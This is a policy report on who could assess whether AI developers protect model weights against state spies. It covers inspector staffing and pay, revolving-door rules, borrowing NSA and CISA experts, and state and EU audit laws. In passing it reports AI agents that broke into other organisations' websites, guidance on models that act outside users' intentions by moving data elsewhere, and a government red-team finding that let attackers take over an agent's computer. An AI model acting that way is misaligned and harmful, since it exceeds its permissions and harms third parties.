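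Nuclear operators report performance figures and security events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which concentrates its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems. It also stations resident inspectors at reactors, where they get to know a plant over years. The commission's pay scale stops at $197,200, which suggests that a government can build an expert inspectorate on ordinary pay, although nuclear inspectors rarely have offers from AI companies at twice their salary.

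An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise, as Mitch and colleagues point out, and could know each of them well. They imagine a new federal body with its own inspectors, and red-team tests by the NSA or CISA for the developers of the most powerful models. CISA once spent eight months attacking a single federal agency, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three. At eight months per test, testing six developers every year would require four teams. With six people per team, the regulator would need 24 testers, who would cost about $6.5 million at the top Homeland Security technical salary.

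Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on actual security to say which of the regimes they compared protects best, and they spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies. Their evidence shows more about how an inspectorate fails than about what a good one would achieve. They warn that government red teams already have trouble keeping staff and meeting demand.

### When assessors leave for developers

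Someone who assesses a developer may hope to work there later. That could make the assessor lenient, or eager to demonstrate skill by finding serious faults. Studies of other regulators support both possibilities.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied SEC lawyers who enforced the rules on public companies. Those who later joined law firms that defend such companies had generally been tougher while in government, perhaps because a strong record impressed future employers. There were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington.

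Security assessors are in some ways like patent examiners, since both deal repeatedly with companies that could hire them. That prospect may make assessors lenient, but finding a way to reach a developer's model weights is also convincing evidence of skill. The risk of leniency is probably greatest in borderline judgements, which outsiders cannot check and a future employer may remember.

An AI regulator could copy the American rule that bars a senior examiner who has led the examination of a bank from working for that bank for a year after leaving the agency. For AI, the ban should cover anyone who signed a verdict on the developer in the previous two years, and the regulator could pay their salary during the wait. At the top of Homeland Security's technical pay range, this would cost $214,500 per person. Without that payment, the ban might deter the specialists the regulator most wants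 to hire.

### Mission and experience as reasons to join

Some people take government jobs for less money because they want to work on national security. A government can also offer lawful practice in breaking into foreign networks and access to secret reports about other states' operations, which no private employer can match on its own. Many federal cyber staff seem keen on new experience. HSToday's *GAO* reports that 634 of them applied for temporary posts at other agencies, though only eight got approval.

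Government experience also raises later pay, but perhaps not by enough to make up for the lost income. Someone who could earn $360,000 at a developer but takes $214,500 from Homeland Security for two years gives up $291,000 in salary. If the experience then raises their pay by $50,000 a year, they need about six years to make up the loss. If they also give up $300,000 a year in equity, they need almost 18. The government job makes much more financial sense for someone early in their career who couldn't yet get a job at a developer, because they give up less.

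Mission and training may be enough to attract capable junior staff, but a regulator will usually have to pay more for someone who has already planned or investigated state intrusions. The appeal of public service also depends on how the government treats its staff. CISA has lost about a third of its workforce and its retention bonuses, so a promise of secure and meaningful work there is less convincing to recruits than it was.

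A new regulator could offer experienced specialists fixed terms of two or three years at the highest pay the law allows. It should apply for their clearances as soon as they accept and give them other work while they wait, such as inspecting systems that involve no state secrets. Junior staff should work beside them from the start, since some specialists will leave when their terms end.

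## Borrowing experts from national cyber agencies

A regulator that can't hire enough specialists in state intrusion can borrow them from national cyber agencies. Borrowed staff usually have a security clearance, and their knowledge is more recent than that of people who left those agencies years ago. But they still answer to an agency that may have its own interests in the developer.

### Ways to borrow and who pays

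An agency can lend an expert (secondment), join a mixed team, sell a service, brief an official or carry out the whole assessment itself. The table shows the usual US legal basis for each.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Who pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment to a state | Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Negotiable | Two years, plus an extension of up to two more |
| Secondment to another federal agency | Agreement under the Economy Act | Usually the host | Not open to states |
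| Joint team | Memorandum between agencies | Usually each agency pays its own staff | It may be unclear who decides |
| Paid service for a state | Intergovernmental Cooperation Act | The state | The agency can refuse |
| Classified briefing | A clearance that a federal agency sponsors | Mostly the agency | The official can't repeat the reasons |
| Assessment by the agency | CISA's power to assess risks on request | CISA | The developer must agree |

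The Intergovernmental Personnel Act is probably the most useful of these for a state. The agency, the state and the employee sign an agreement on the work, how long it will last and how to split the cost. The employee can stay on the federal payroll, so a state can borrow someone its own pay scale wouldn't attract. Afterwards the employee must generally work for the federal government for at least as long as the loan lasted, which discourages a quick move to a developer. Universities and many non-profits can borrow people under the same Act, but companies can't. The Act doesn't cover military personnel, so a state can't use it to borrow many of the 511 skilled people estimated to be in the Cyber Mission Force.

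A US state that wants a finished report can ask a federal agency for one. The Intergovernmental Cooperation Act allows federal agencies to carry out technical tests for a state that asks in writing and pays the cost.

British government departments lend each other staff by agreement, and the host usually pays. The law that governs GCHQ allows it to advise organisations outside government on protecting information. Companies also lend staff to the NCSC part-time through the Industry 100 scheme, and keep paying them. If a developer took part, its employees shouldn't work on advice that the NCSC would use to judge it.

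### What AI institutes and cyber agencies do together

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests models for risks to national security. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Its agreements with developers allow classified testing and let evaluators from other agencies take part through TRAINS, a group set up in 2024 whose members include the NSA, CISA and the national laboratories.

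TRAINS is already the kind of joint team a regulator would want, but these agreements are for testing models. CAISI would also depend heavily on its partners. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told CNN that CAISI lacks the big companies' manpower, technical staff and computing power (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

CAISI's work on AI products has come closer to security assessment. In 2025 it found two new flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within a day. The test required intrusion skills, but it targeted a customer product rather than the systems that hold the weights.

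The NSA opened an AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect American AI from foreign attackers. It now appears as the Super Intelligence Security Center, because the president ordered agencies on 29 September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Crowell & Moring explain. On 20 October the centre, CISA and NIST's AI centre published ten practices for handling models that act outside their users' intentions, for example by moving sensitive data to another system, according to an NSA press release (2026). A developer that could stop its own agents from doing this would also be somewhat harder to steal from, but the guidance isn't about foreign spies.

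In Section 6601 of the defence act of December 2025, Congress requires the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by states, and to work with outside bodies on it, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). Assessors could use this guidance as a checklist, but the NSA can write it without inspecting anyone.

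Links are closer in Britain, where GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became AISI, and AISI and the NCSC are partners in a research laboratory for AI security. Reviewing a developer's plans for storing its weights would need much the same skill as the NCSC's review of AISI's Zero Energy range. But in that review the NCSC missed the route that OpenAI's models later found, so a client shouldn't rely only on a national agency's review of documents.

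Canada and Australia have also put their AI institutes in civilian departments and their cyber centres inside signals-intelligence agencies. Canada's Communications Security Establishment has an unusually clear power to help private companies. It can enter a company's systems to protect them if a minister authorises it, the government has designated the systems as important, and the owner has asked in writing. France's AI evaluation institute brings together the national cyber agency, ANSSI, and three research and testing bodies. Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, has its own AI specialists.

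Anyone who asks one of these institutes for an assessment should first find out how many people it has on loan, what they did at their home agency and how long they will stay. An institute can have excellent relations with intelligence agencies but no staff who have investigated a tampered chip.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the NSA a central role in testing models. It required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director uses the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting the White House, CISA and others. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

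The 30-day period was previously 90 days, according to R&D World (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline.

The order aims, among other things, to protect American intellectual property from theft, but the benchmark measures what a model could do to other people's systems. A developer could therefore cooperate fully without anyone examining its own defences. The order may still help indirectly. It requires the government to protect the models it receives against hackers and insiders, so agencies and developers have to discuss what good protection looks like. It also tells the federal personnel office to widen recruitment of cybersecurity specialists, whom the government might later be able to lend.

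Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that the NSA labels models using a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). This complaint would be more serious if the NSA graded a company's security, because the company could lose customers over a bad grade. The company would need a way to challenge the facts behind its grade, even if it couldn't see the secret part of the reasoning.

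### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Under its charter, the group must review AI's risks and the government's current systems for reporting breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

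Clayton has no background in the technology industry (AFP, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026), but he once chaired the SEC, so he knows the rules on auditors' independence. More usefully, he oversees the intelligence agencies, and one of his fellow leaders, Scott Kupor, runs the federal personnel office. Together they could arrange for specialists to work on developers' defences without waiting for a new law.

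They also have a reason to. On 13 October prosecutors announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer who they allege hid a recording device in an office used for confidential meetings. Clayton said that week that companies and the government both needed to be wary of foreign espionage (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). Such an allegation is more a matter for counterintelligence specialists than for hackers, so the Force should also consider lending people from outside the cyber agencies.

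Still, the Force's reported charter contains no instruction to assess developers. The Force's main stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI, which could make it reluctant to demand controls that slow those companies down.

### Why an agency might withhold a flaw

An agency that breaks into foreign networks has a reason to keep quiet about flaws it uses. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the tool that exploited it. Criminals and North Korean hackers then used the flaw to damage computers around the world in 2017.

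The NSA also discloses many flaws. In 2015 it said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, and in 2020 it publicly reported a serious Windows flaw that it could have kept secret. The 91% is the agency's own figure and doesn't show how long it kept each flaw before disclosing it. The remaining flaws include some that the manufacturers had already fixed. But an agency would most like to keep the flaws that open well-defended networks.

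The US and Britain both have formal procedures for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, and officials from the defensive side take part. Before a test starts, a developer or regulator could ask for a stronger promise that the agency will report every route it finds to the weights, or at least tell the developer what to change without saying why. The agency might refuse, and even if it agreed, nobody outside could check that it had kept its word.

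Another remedy is to separate defence from attack. In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive staff to a separate agency. Instead, the NSA began merging its offensive and defensive operations in 2016 but never finished, according to RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026), which relays other reporting. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency is now reorganising again into five centres, including one for cybersecurity and one for global intelligence, which its elite hackers are expected to join.

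This formally separates the two groups, but both still answer to General Joshua Rudd, who also commands Cyber Command. The reorganisation may also make specialists harder to borrow. A former official said the NSA was begging people who had left, especially leaders, to come back, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026).

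Fully separating defensive from offensive cyber work, as France and Germany do, makes the defensive agency less tempted to hide flaws but also less likely to know about them. CISA has no foreign-intelligence mission, but it has lost staff, and in April it still lacked Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the NSA and CAISI already had, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). It got access in June. A purely defensive agency is a good choice for finding ordinary weaknesses. A regulator needs people who have done offensive work to find altered chips and unknown flaws, and it has to accept some risk that they will hold something back.

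### Agencies that want or buy the models

NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). An agency with that goal could use a security assessment to learn how a developer's systems work or to press for better access.

An agency can test a developer's defences without using the model. The developer could store a file of random numbers, as large as the weights and protected in the same way, and ask the agency's team to steal it. The team would still learn the layout of the developer's network. The developer could require the team to keep its notes on the premises, but the team would remember the important parts. American developers may accept this risk from their own government more readily than a European company would from the NSA.

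Agencies are also customers of AI developers. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that the Pentagon had agreed by May to use seven companies' AI on its classified networks. The NSA has been testing Mythos for finding weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It has a strong interest in stopping those countries from stealing the same model, so it may well be a strict assessor in private. It may be gentler in public, because a damning verdict could interrupt its access to the model.

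An agency could also be biased against a developer. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on military use of its models. A bad grade from the NSA would look like part of that dispute, even if it was fair.

A civilian body could lead the assessment and borrow the agency's specialists, so that at least the final judgment would not rest with one of the developers' customers. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it is also the government's main contact for the AI industry, and Elizabeth Kelly, who led it under its earlier name, now works at Anthropic. CAISI would need rules on its own staff moving to developers.

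### Verdicts without reasons

Agencies often publish a conclusion and keep the evidence secret. For example, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director assessed the discoveries behind December's encryption warnings together with the AI companies but didn't say which systems were affected, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the three jointly said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA, in separate advice, called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". Both assessments may be true, but outsiders have little way to decide how worried to be.

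A graded verdict would be more useful than such phrases if the agency defined the grades beforehand. The agency could say whether an OC4 attacker would probably fail, which settings it examined and how confident it was. A second cleared team, or an inspector general, could read the secret evidence and publicly confirm that it supports the grade. That review would catch a careless or political verdict, though both teams might share blind spots.

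Secrecy can also spread to work that used to be public. In June, after reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the administration to let CAISI publish where possible and to work with the NSA. CAISI and AISI still published a joint assessment of a Chinese model in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). But test results for a rival country's model are easier to publish than results for models that an American company shares voluntarily.

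### A state regulator checks a claim of SL4

Suppose a developer tells a state regulator that its newest model is protected to SL4, and the regulator wants a federal agency to check.

1. The regulator separates the two meanings of the claim. An ordinary auditor can check whether the developer has taken the measures on RAND's list. The agency is needed only for the other question, whether an intelligence service on a standard operation would probably fail.
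2. The regulator asks CISA for an assessment or offers to pay a federal agency for one. The agency can refuse, and the developer has to consent to any attack on its systems.
3. All three sign an agreement on the systems to test, the grades, and what each will receive. The regulator should get the developer's documents directly, under its own powers. If the developer gives them to CISA as protected critical infrastructure information, federal law restricts what a state may do with the copies it receives from CISA.
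4. The agency tests, shows the developer the faults it can reveal, and sends the regulator a grade and an unclassified report.

| Subject | What the regulator could be told | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The systems and dates | That a foreign service wouldn't have chosen others |
| Team | Its size and specialisms | The members' skill, if their names are secret |
| Ordinary faults | Details, if the developer agrees | Little, since another firm can repeat the test |
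| Secret methods | That the agency considered them | Which ones, and whether it left any out |
| Grade | Whether an OC4 attacker would probably fail | How the agency weighed the secret evidence |

A failing grade is easier to use than a passing one, because the agency can show the developer at least one way in and the regulator can ask the developer whether it disputes the finding. The regulator can't check the finding this way if the only way in is secret.

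A passing grade is harder to interpret. With the earlier formula and a starting confidence of 10%, a pass from a team that would breach 90% of insecure developers raises confidence to 53% if the agency reports every success. If it withheld 9% of its successes, the most its 2015 figure allows, confidence would rise only to 38%. If it withheld half, confidence would rise only to 17%. Even a little secrecy matters a lot when the testers are very good, because developers whose breaches were hidden then make up a large share of the insecure developers that pass.

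The agency might also decline to give a grade. The regulator shouldn't count a refusal as a pass, but can't safely count it as a fail either. If the agency refused only when it had found a secret flaw, refusing would reveal that the flaw existed, so the agency has a reason to refuse in other cases too.

Finally, the grade applies only to the systems as they were during the test. If the test lasted eight months, like one CISA ran against a federal agency, the developer could release about five new models during it, based on the median gap of 49 days between releases that R&D World reports for leading developers in 2026. The regulator should require the developer to report any change to where it stores weights or how staff access them. It should also ask the agency in advance which changes would invalidate the grade.

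## Who can assess security for California and New York

California and New York both have laws about how developers protect their models, so each state needs people who can understand a federal agency's grade for a developer's defences. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the duties in both laws fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations.

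A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages severe risks, including how it protects unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company. The two states require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But each developer decides how strong its protection should be, and could lawfully write that it doesn't try to stop state attackers, as Anthropic did in its August risk report. A developer breaks the law if it claims protection that it knows it lacks, so the states need someone who can judge whether it has the protection it claims.

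### The offices and their staff

Six bodies share the work. In the table, "to ask" means that a client would have to get the answer from the office itself.

| Body | Main duty | Money | Staff | Security experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and risk summaries | To ask | To ask | Runs the state's cybersecurity centre |
| California Attorney General | Sues under SB 53 | To ask | To ask | To ask |
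| California Government Operations Agency | Designates and registers AI auditors | Auditors' fees, once the registry opens | Neither law sets a number | Oversees the state's Department of Technology |
| New York's DIGIT office | Registers developers, receives reports and can fine them for some failures | $10.4 million, and fees on developers | One full-time hire by 21 September 2026 | Borrows cybersecurity staff from its parent department |
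| New York Attorney General's ASSET unit | Sues under the RAISE Act | To ask | Head named, lawyers being recruited | To ask |
| Center at Binghamton University | Evaluates AI systems and helps review frameworks | $55 million in donations and capital | To ask | To ask |

California's Office of Emergency Services probably has the best contacts of the three Californian bodies. Its cybersecurity centre works with the FBI and with the state's Military Department, which includes the National Guard and already tests the networks of other state bodies. But SB 53 only gives the office reports and doesn't give it the right to test a developer's network. The office may not hear of a theft either, because California counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. A foreign service that secretly copies a model may hurt nobody for years. New York's definition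 also includes unauthorised access and exfiltration (copying data out), according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. If that definition has the same condition about injury, New York could also miss the theft.

DIGIT, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, is part of New York's Department of Financial Services. Its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who teaches compliance and used to run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). His background prepares him well to check what companies file, but not to judge whether a spy could get past their security.

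The $10.4 million has to pay for computer systems as well as staff, and in September the state had not announced how big the office would become, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports, without giving numbers, that department staff with expertise in cybersecurity and AI were already helping and that more full-time employees were due within months.

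New York's Attorney General announced the ASSET unit in November and chose Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from her office, to lead it. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the unit was recruiting attorneys. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the unit is also supposed to provide technical expertise to other investigations, so a client should ask how many of its recruits are engineers.

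Colin Ahern, New York's Director of Security and Intelligence, has a relevant background as a former army officer with nearly two decades in intelligence and security. His duties include coordinating the response to foreign threats with federal partners, according to the New York Governor's Office announcement *Governor Hochul Appoints New York State's First-Ever Director of Security and Intelligence*. The announcement gives him no role under the RAISE Act, but he would be a sensible person for DIGIT to consult.

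### What New York's financial examiners could lend

The Department of Financial Services also enforces a cybersecurity regulation for the banks, insurers and other financial companies it supervises, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* points out. These companies must generally commission penetration tests every year, report serious incidents within 72 hours and declare each year whether they comply. The department's examiners therefore have practice reading test reports, noticing what a tester left out and checking that a company fixed what the tester found.

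They also have some experience with state attackers. In 2021 the department published a report on how the companies it regulates had responded to the SolarWinds attack, a Russian espionage operation that spread through tampered software updates. But the report covered what companies did once the attack was public, so the department did not have to predict whether a company would keep the Russians out.

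The examiners could therefore help DIGIT assess ordinary software weaknesses and a developer's response to intruders. They probably could not judge whether a developer can withstand altered chips, radio leaks or the recruitment of its engineers by spies. DIGIT could borrow two or three examiners to read developers' test reports and list the attack methods that nobody had tested.

The department may also be able to ask for better evidence. The amended Act gives it broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It could try to require any developer that claims to resist state attackers to disclose who tested its security, when, and which systems they attacked. Its lawyers would have to determine whether it could also order a red-team test.

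### How California will designate auditors

SB 813 creates the title of independent verification organization (IVO) for AI auditors designated by the Government Operations Agency. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria. It sets no date for the first designation, so California may have no IVOs until well into 2028 or later.

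An applicant will submit its qualifications, its proposed methods and evidence that it meets the criteria. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant:

- can assess the risks that an AI system or model poses;
- employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise";
- manages its conflicts of interest;
- is independent of the companies it assesses.

An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example for misleading the agency or for lapses in its own cybersecurity.

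Hiring an IVO is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad report can choose not to hire one. A court may treat an audit as relevant but not as conclusive.

The title of IVO is also weak evidence that an organization can assess protection against theft, because an IVO's expertise is in the risks a model *poses*, whereas a stolen model is first of all a failure to protect it. A June draft of the bill would have set up a state commission on AI standards and made it consider whether an IVO could assess a system's security, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The enacted law has no such commission, and its criteria don't contain the word "security". The Government Operations Agency can restore security as a consideration, because the four in the law are only a minimum. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety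 experts and engineers from competing AI companies. SB 813 reserves no place in these groups for people who have investigated spies, so the agency would have to invite them.

### Registration, interests and job offers

A second law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency. The term means an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 53 makes large developers follow their frameworks, so an audit of how they protect weights would probably count.

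To register, an auditor provides its certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedure. The agency publishes these with a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditor. Registration doesn't test an auditor's skill, so a client can use the registry to find names and documents but still has to judge that skill for itself.

The conflict-of-interest rules resemble those for financial auditors. A firm can't audit a developer if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it can't audit its own work. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic could well disqualify it if the agency reads the rules strictly.

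The clause on job offers is weaker. An individual may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the developer while taking part in the audit. An earlier draft, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), would have banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version has no waiting period, so someone could finish a lenient audit and apply to the developer days later.

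People who move from the developer to an auditor face a longer wait. For 12 months after leaving, they can't audit anything they had material responsibility for or took a material part in. They can audit other parts of the company immediately, which is reasonable when so few people are qualified.

The law treats licensed accountants separately. They satisfy its rules on independence and skill by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. Those standards require competence, but the board seems poorly suited to judge whether an accounting firm understands Chinese or Russian intrusion methods.

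Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 mentions state attackers. AB 1405 comes closest by requiring an audit team to have, collectively, "any specialized expertise necessary for the subject matter and scope of the audit". If the scope includes a claim about resisting intelligence services, a team of ordinary penetration testers would arguably break the law, but nobody checks the team beforehand. The agency can investigate after a complaint, and must give the audit firm a chance to correct the violation before removing it from the registry. A firm can also avoid needing that expertise by agreeing to a narrower scope.

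For a client, the most useful clause requires the audit report to list anything in scope that the auditors didn't assess, and any serious gaps in their evidence or access. But the report goes to the developer, not the state. A board, insurer or official who wants to rely on it should ask for that list first.

### From a published claim to a lawsuit

Suppose a developer's framework contains the sentence "We protect our model weights against state attackers", and the sentence is false.

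In California, no office has to approve the framework, so perhaps nobody in state government reads it. The Office of Emergency Services would see the sentence only if an incident report or risk summary pointed its staff to it. The office could ask the Military Department's testers for help, but they would need the developer's permission to attack its network. The Government Operations Agency doesn't read frameworks either. From 2028, an IVO might test the claim if the developer hired one to do so.

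That leaves the Attorney General, whose lawyers would probably read the sentence after a tip from an employee. They can demand documents and testimony, and hire an expert to interpret them. If they prove that the developer made a materially false statement, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

New York's process begins earlier. DIGIT reviews frameworks with the Binghamton centre, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, so Gilman's staff or the university's researchers should see the claim. The department's examiners could ask for the test reports behind it, but none of them is known to be able to test it against a state's methods. If they doubt the claim, the ASSET unit can sue over materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework.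 The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Phillips' lawyers would first have to show that the sentence concerns catastrophic risk. That means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as one in which a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Because the definition includes risks from how a developer stores a model, the lawyers could argue that badly stored weights may reach someone who would use them to cause such an incident.

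In both states, the difficulty of the case would depend on how the claim is worded. If a developer's framework states that no laptop holds the weights, a regulator can disprove it by finding one that does. A claim to "protect against state attackers" is a prediction, and RAND's experts disagreed so much that the developer could find a respectable expert to defend it. A regulator should therefore press developers to replace such claims with facts that an ordinary auditor can check, and ask specialists whether those facts are enough to support the original claim.

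The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any large developer. An AAL-2 audit costs at least that much. If a false claim had a 10% chance of bringing the maximum fine for a first violation, the expected fine would be at most a tenth of the audit's price. Developers have other reasons to be truthful, such as their reputation and government contracts, but the fine alone wouldn't be enough reason for them to pay for a serious test.

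### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has requirements similar to those of California and New York. From 2028, it also requires annual independent audits of whether developers comply, even if no employee has complained.

This is an advantage, but a compliance audit can leave out whether the developer could resist state attackers. If the framework promises protection against them and lists ten controls, an auditor could confirm the ten controls and stop there. The phrase "at level 3" on RAND's scale is ambiguous in the same way. Compulsory audits could also encourage developers to make their promises vaguer or delete them to reduce the risk of failing.

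The Illinois audits begin in the year California's IVO criteria are due, and a year before California's registry. The first Illinois auditors will probably start work before anyone can look them up on either Californian list.

### Expertise in the suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026. The case matters to someone appointing an assessor mainly because it may show which specialists the office can call on. That may take a while, because the two sides in California's state courts usually exchange the names of their expert witnesses only weeks before trial. Lawyers also don't have to reveal everyone they consulted before suing.

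Even a strong list of experts might include no one with experience relevant to theft by a state. Legal 500 reports that a few US states have filed or are considering actions, generally under consumer protection law, over AI agents that broke into other organisations' websites. A specialist who can reconstruct what an agent did to someone else's website may never have assessed a developer's own data centre. A client should ask the office whether any of its advisers has investigated an intelligence service.

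### Whether states can buy the expertise

States could hire outside experts to assess security, as they routinely do in other fields. Attorneys general hire expert witnesses in medicine and engineering without keeping surgeons or bridge designers on staff. There is probably enough money too. At the contractor rates assumed earlier, a team of six costs about $800,000 for three months, so half of DIGIT's $10.4 million would pay for six such assessments. Hiring contractors also avoids state pay scales and lets a state choose different specialists for chips, buildings and staff.

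The full cost would be higher, because assessors increasingly need AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and the model METR used came from the same family as the attackers. A state should pay for its assessors' models so that the company under investigation isn't also supplying the assessors.

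The objection is that a state that can't judge security work can't judge which firm to hire for it either. Suppose 20 firms bid. Four of them would breach 90% of insecure developers, and the other 16 would breach only 20%. A firm chosen at random would have, on average, a 34% chance of breaching an insecure developer, so a clean report from it would raise confidence that a developer is secure from 50% to just 60%. A clean report from one of the four strong firms would raise it to 91%. If the state had advisers who picked a strong firm four times out of five, a clean report would raise it to about 81%.

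In 2014 PricewaterhouseCoopers' consulting arm paid $25 million and accepted a two-year suspension from some work for banks that New York's Department of Financial Services regulates. The department had found that the firm, at a Japanese bank's request, softened a report to regulators about the bank's dealings with sanctioned countries. The bank had hired the firm, so the case is a reason for a state to choose and pay its own assessors. It also shows that the department can punish leniency when drafts reveal it, though doing so took about six years. Drafts are less likely to reveal incompetence, because an assessor who never thought of an altered chip wouldn't have mentioned one in any draft.

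The case against is strong, but it concerns only the choice of firm, which is a much smaller job than the assessment. Three or four people who know how intelligence services work could question the bidders' named specialists in a week or two. They don't have to be state employees. The states can't count on borrowing them from federal agencies, the obvious source, because the Trump administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with its policy, as Spangler reports. Ahern could find advisers for New York. Each state's National Guard also has cyber specialists, some of whom have served on Cyber Command missions, and the governor can call on them when they aren't on federal duty.

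The states could also share a panel. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. If they shared assessors' reports the same way, California, New York and Illinois could pay for one good assessment of each developer instead of three mediocre ones. The developer's consent would still matter, because none of these laws clearly gives assessors the access they would need to its systems.

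## Who can assess security for the EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office must judge whether providers of the most capable general-purpose models protect those models, and the buildings and machines that hold them, well enough to satisfy the EU's AI Act. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code requires each signatory to name the attackers it defends against, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others it expects.

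The Code therefore doesn't explicitly require protection against intelligence services. A company could write that it expects attacks only from criminals and disgruntled employees, and the Office would need someone who knows enough about intelligence services to explain why that is unreasonable.

### The Office's own staff

In July 2026 a Commission official said that the Office had 145 staff, including 34 in its compliance unit and 38 in its AI safety unit (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Other counts of the safety unit range from 36 to just over 40. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the highest count in a parliamentary answer and said that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity" (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s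 AI Office*).

In the published part of her answer, she doesn't say how many, and "cybersecurity" could mean anything from investigating Russian intrusions to keeping office networks running. If 10% of the unit had planned, run or investigated a serious intrusion, as assumed earlier for the US Cyber Mission Force, that would be about four people. This is probably an overestimate, because the unit also covers biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI.

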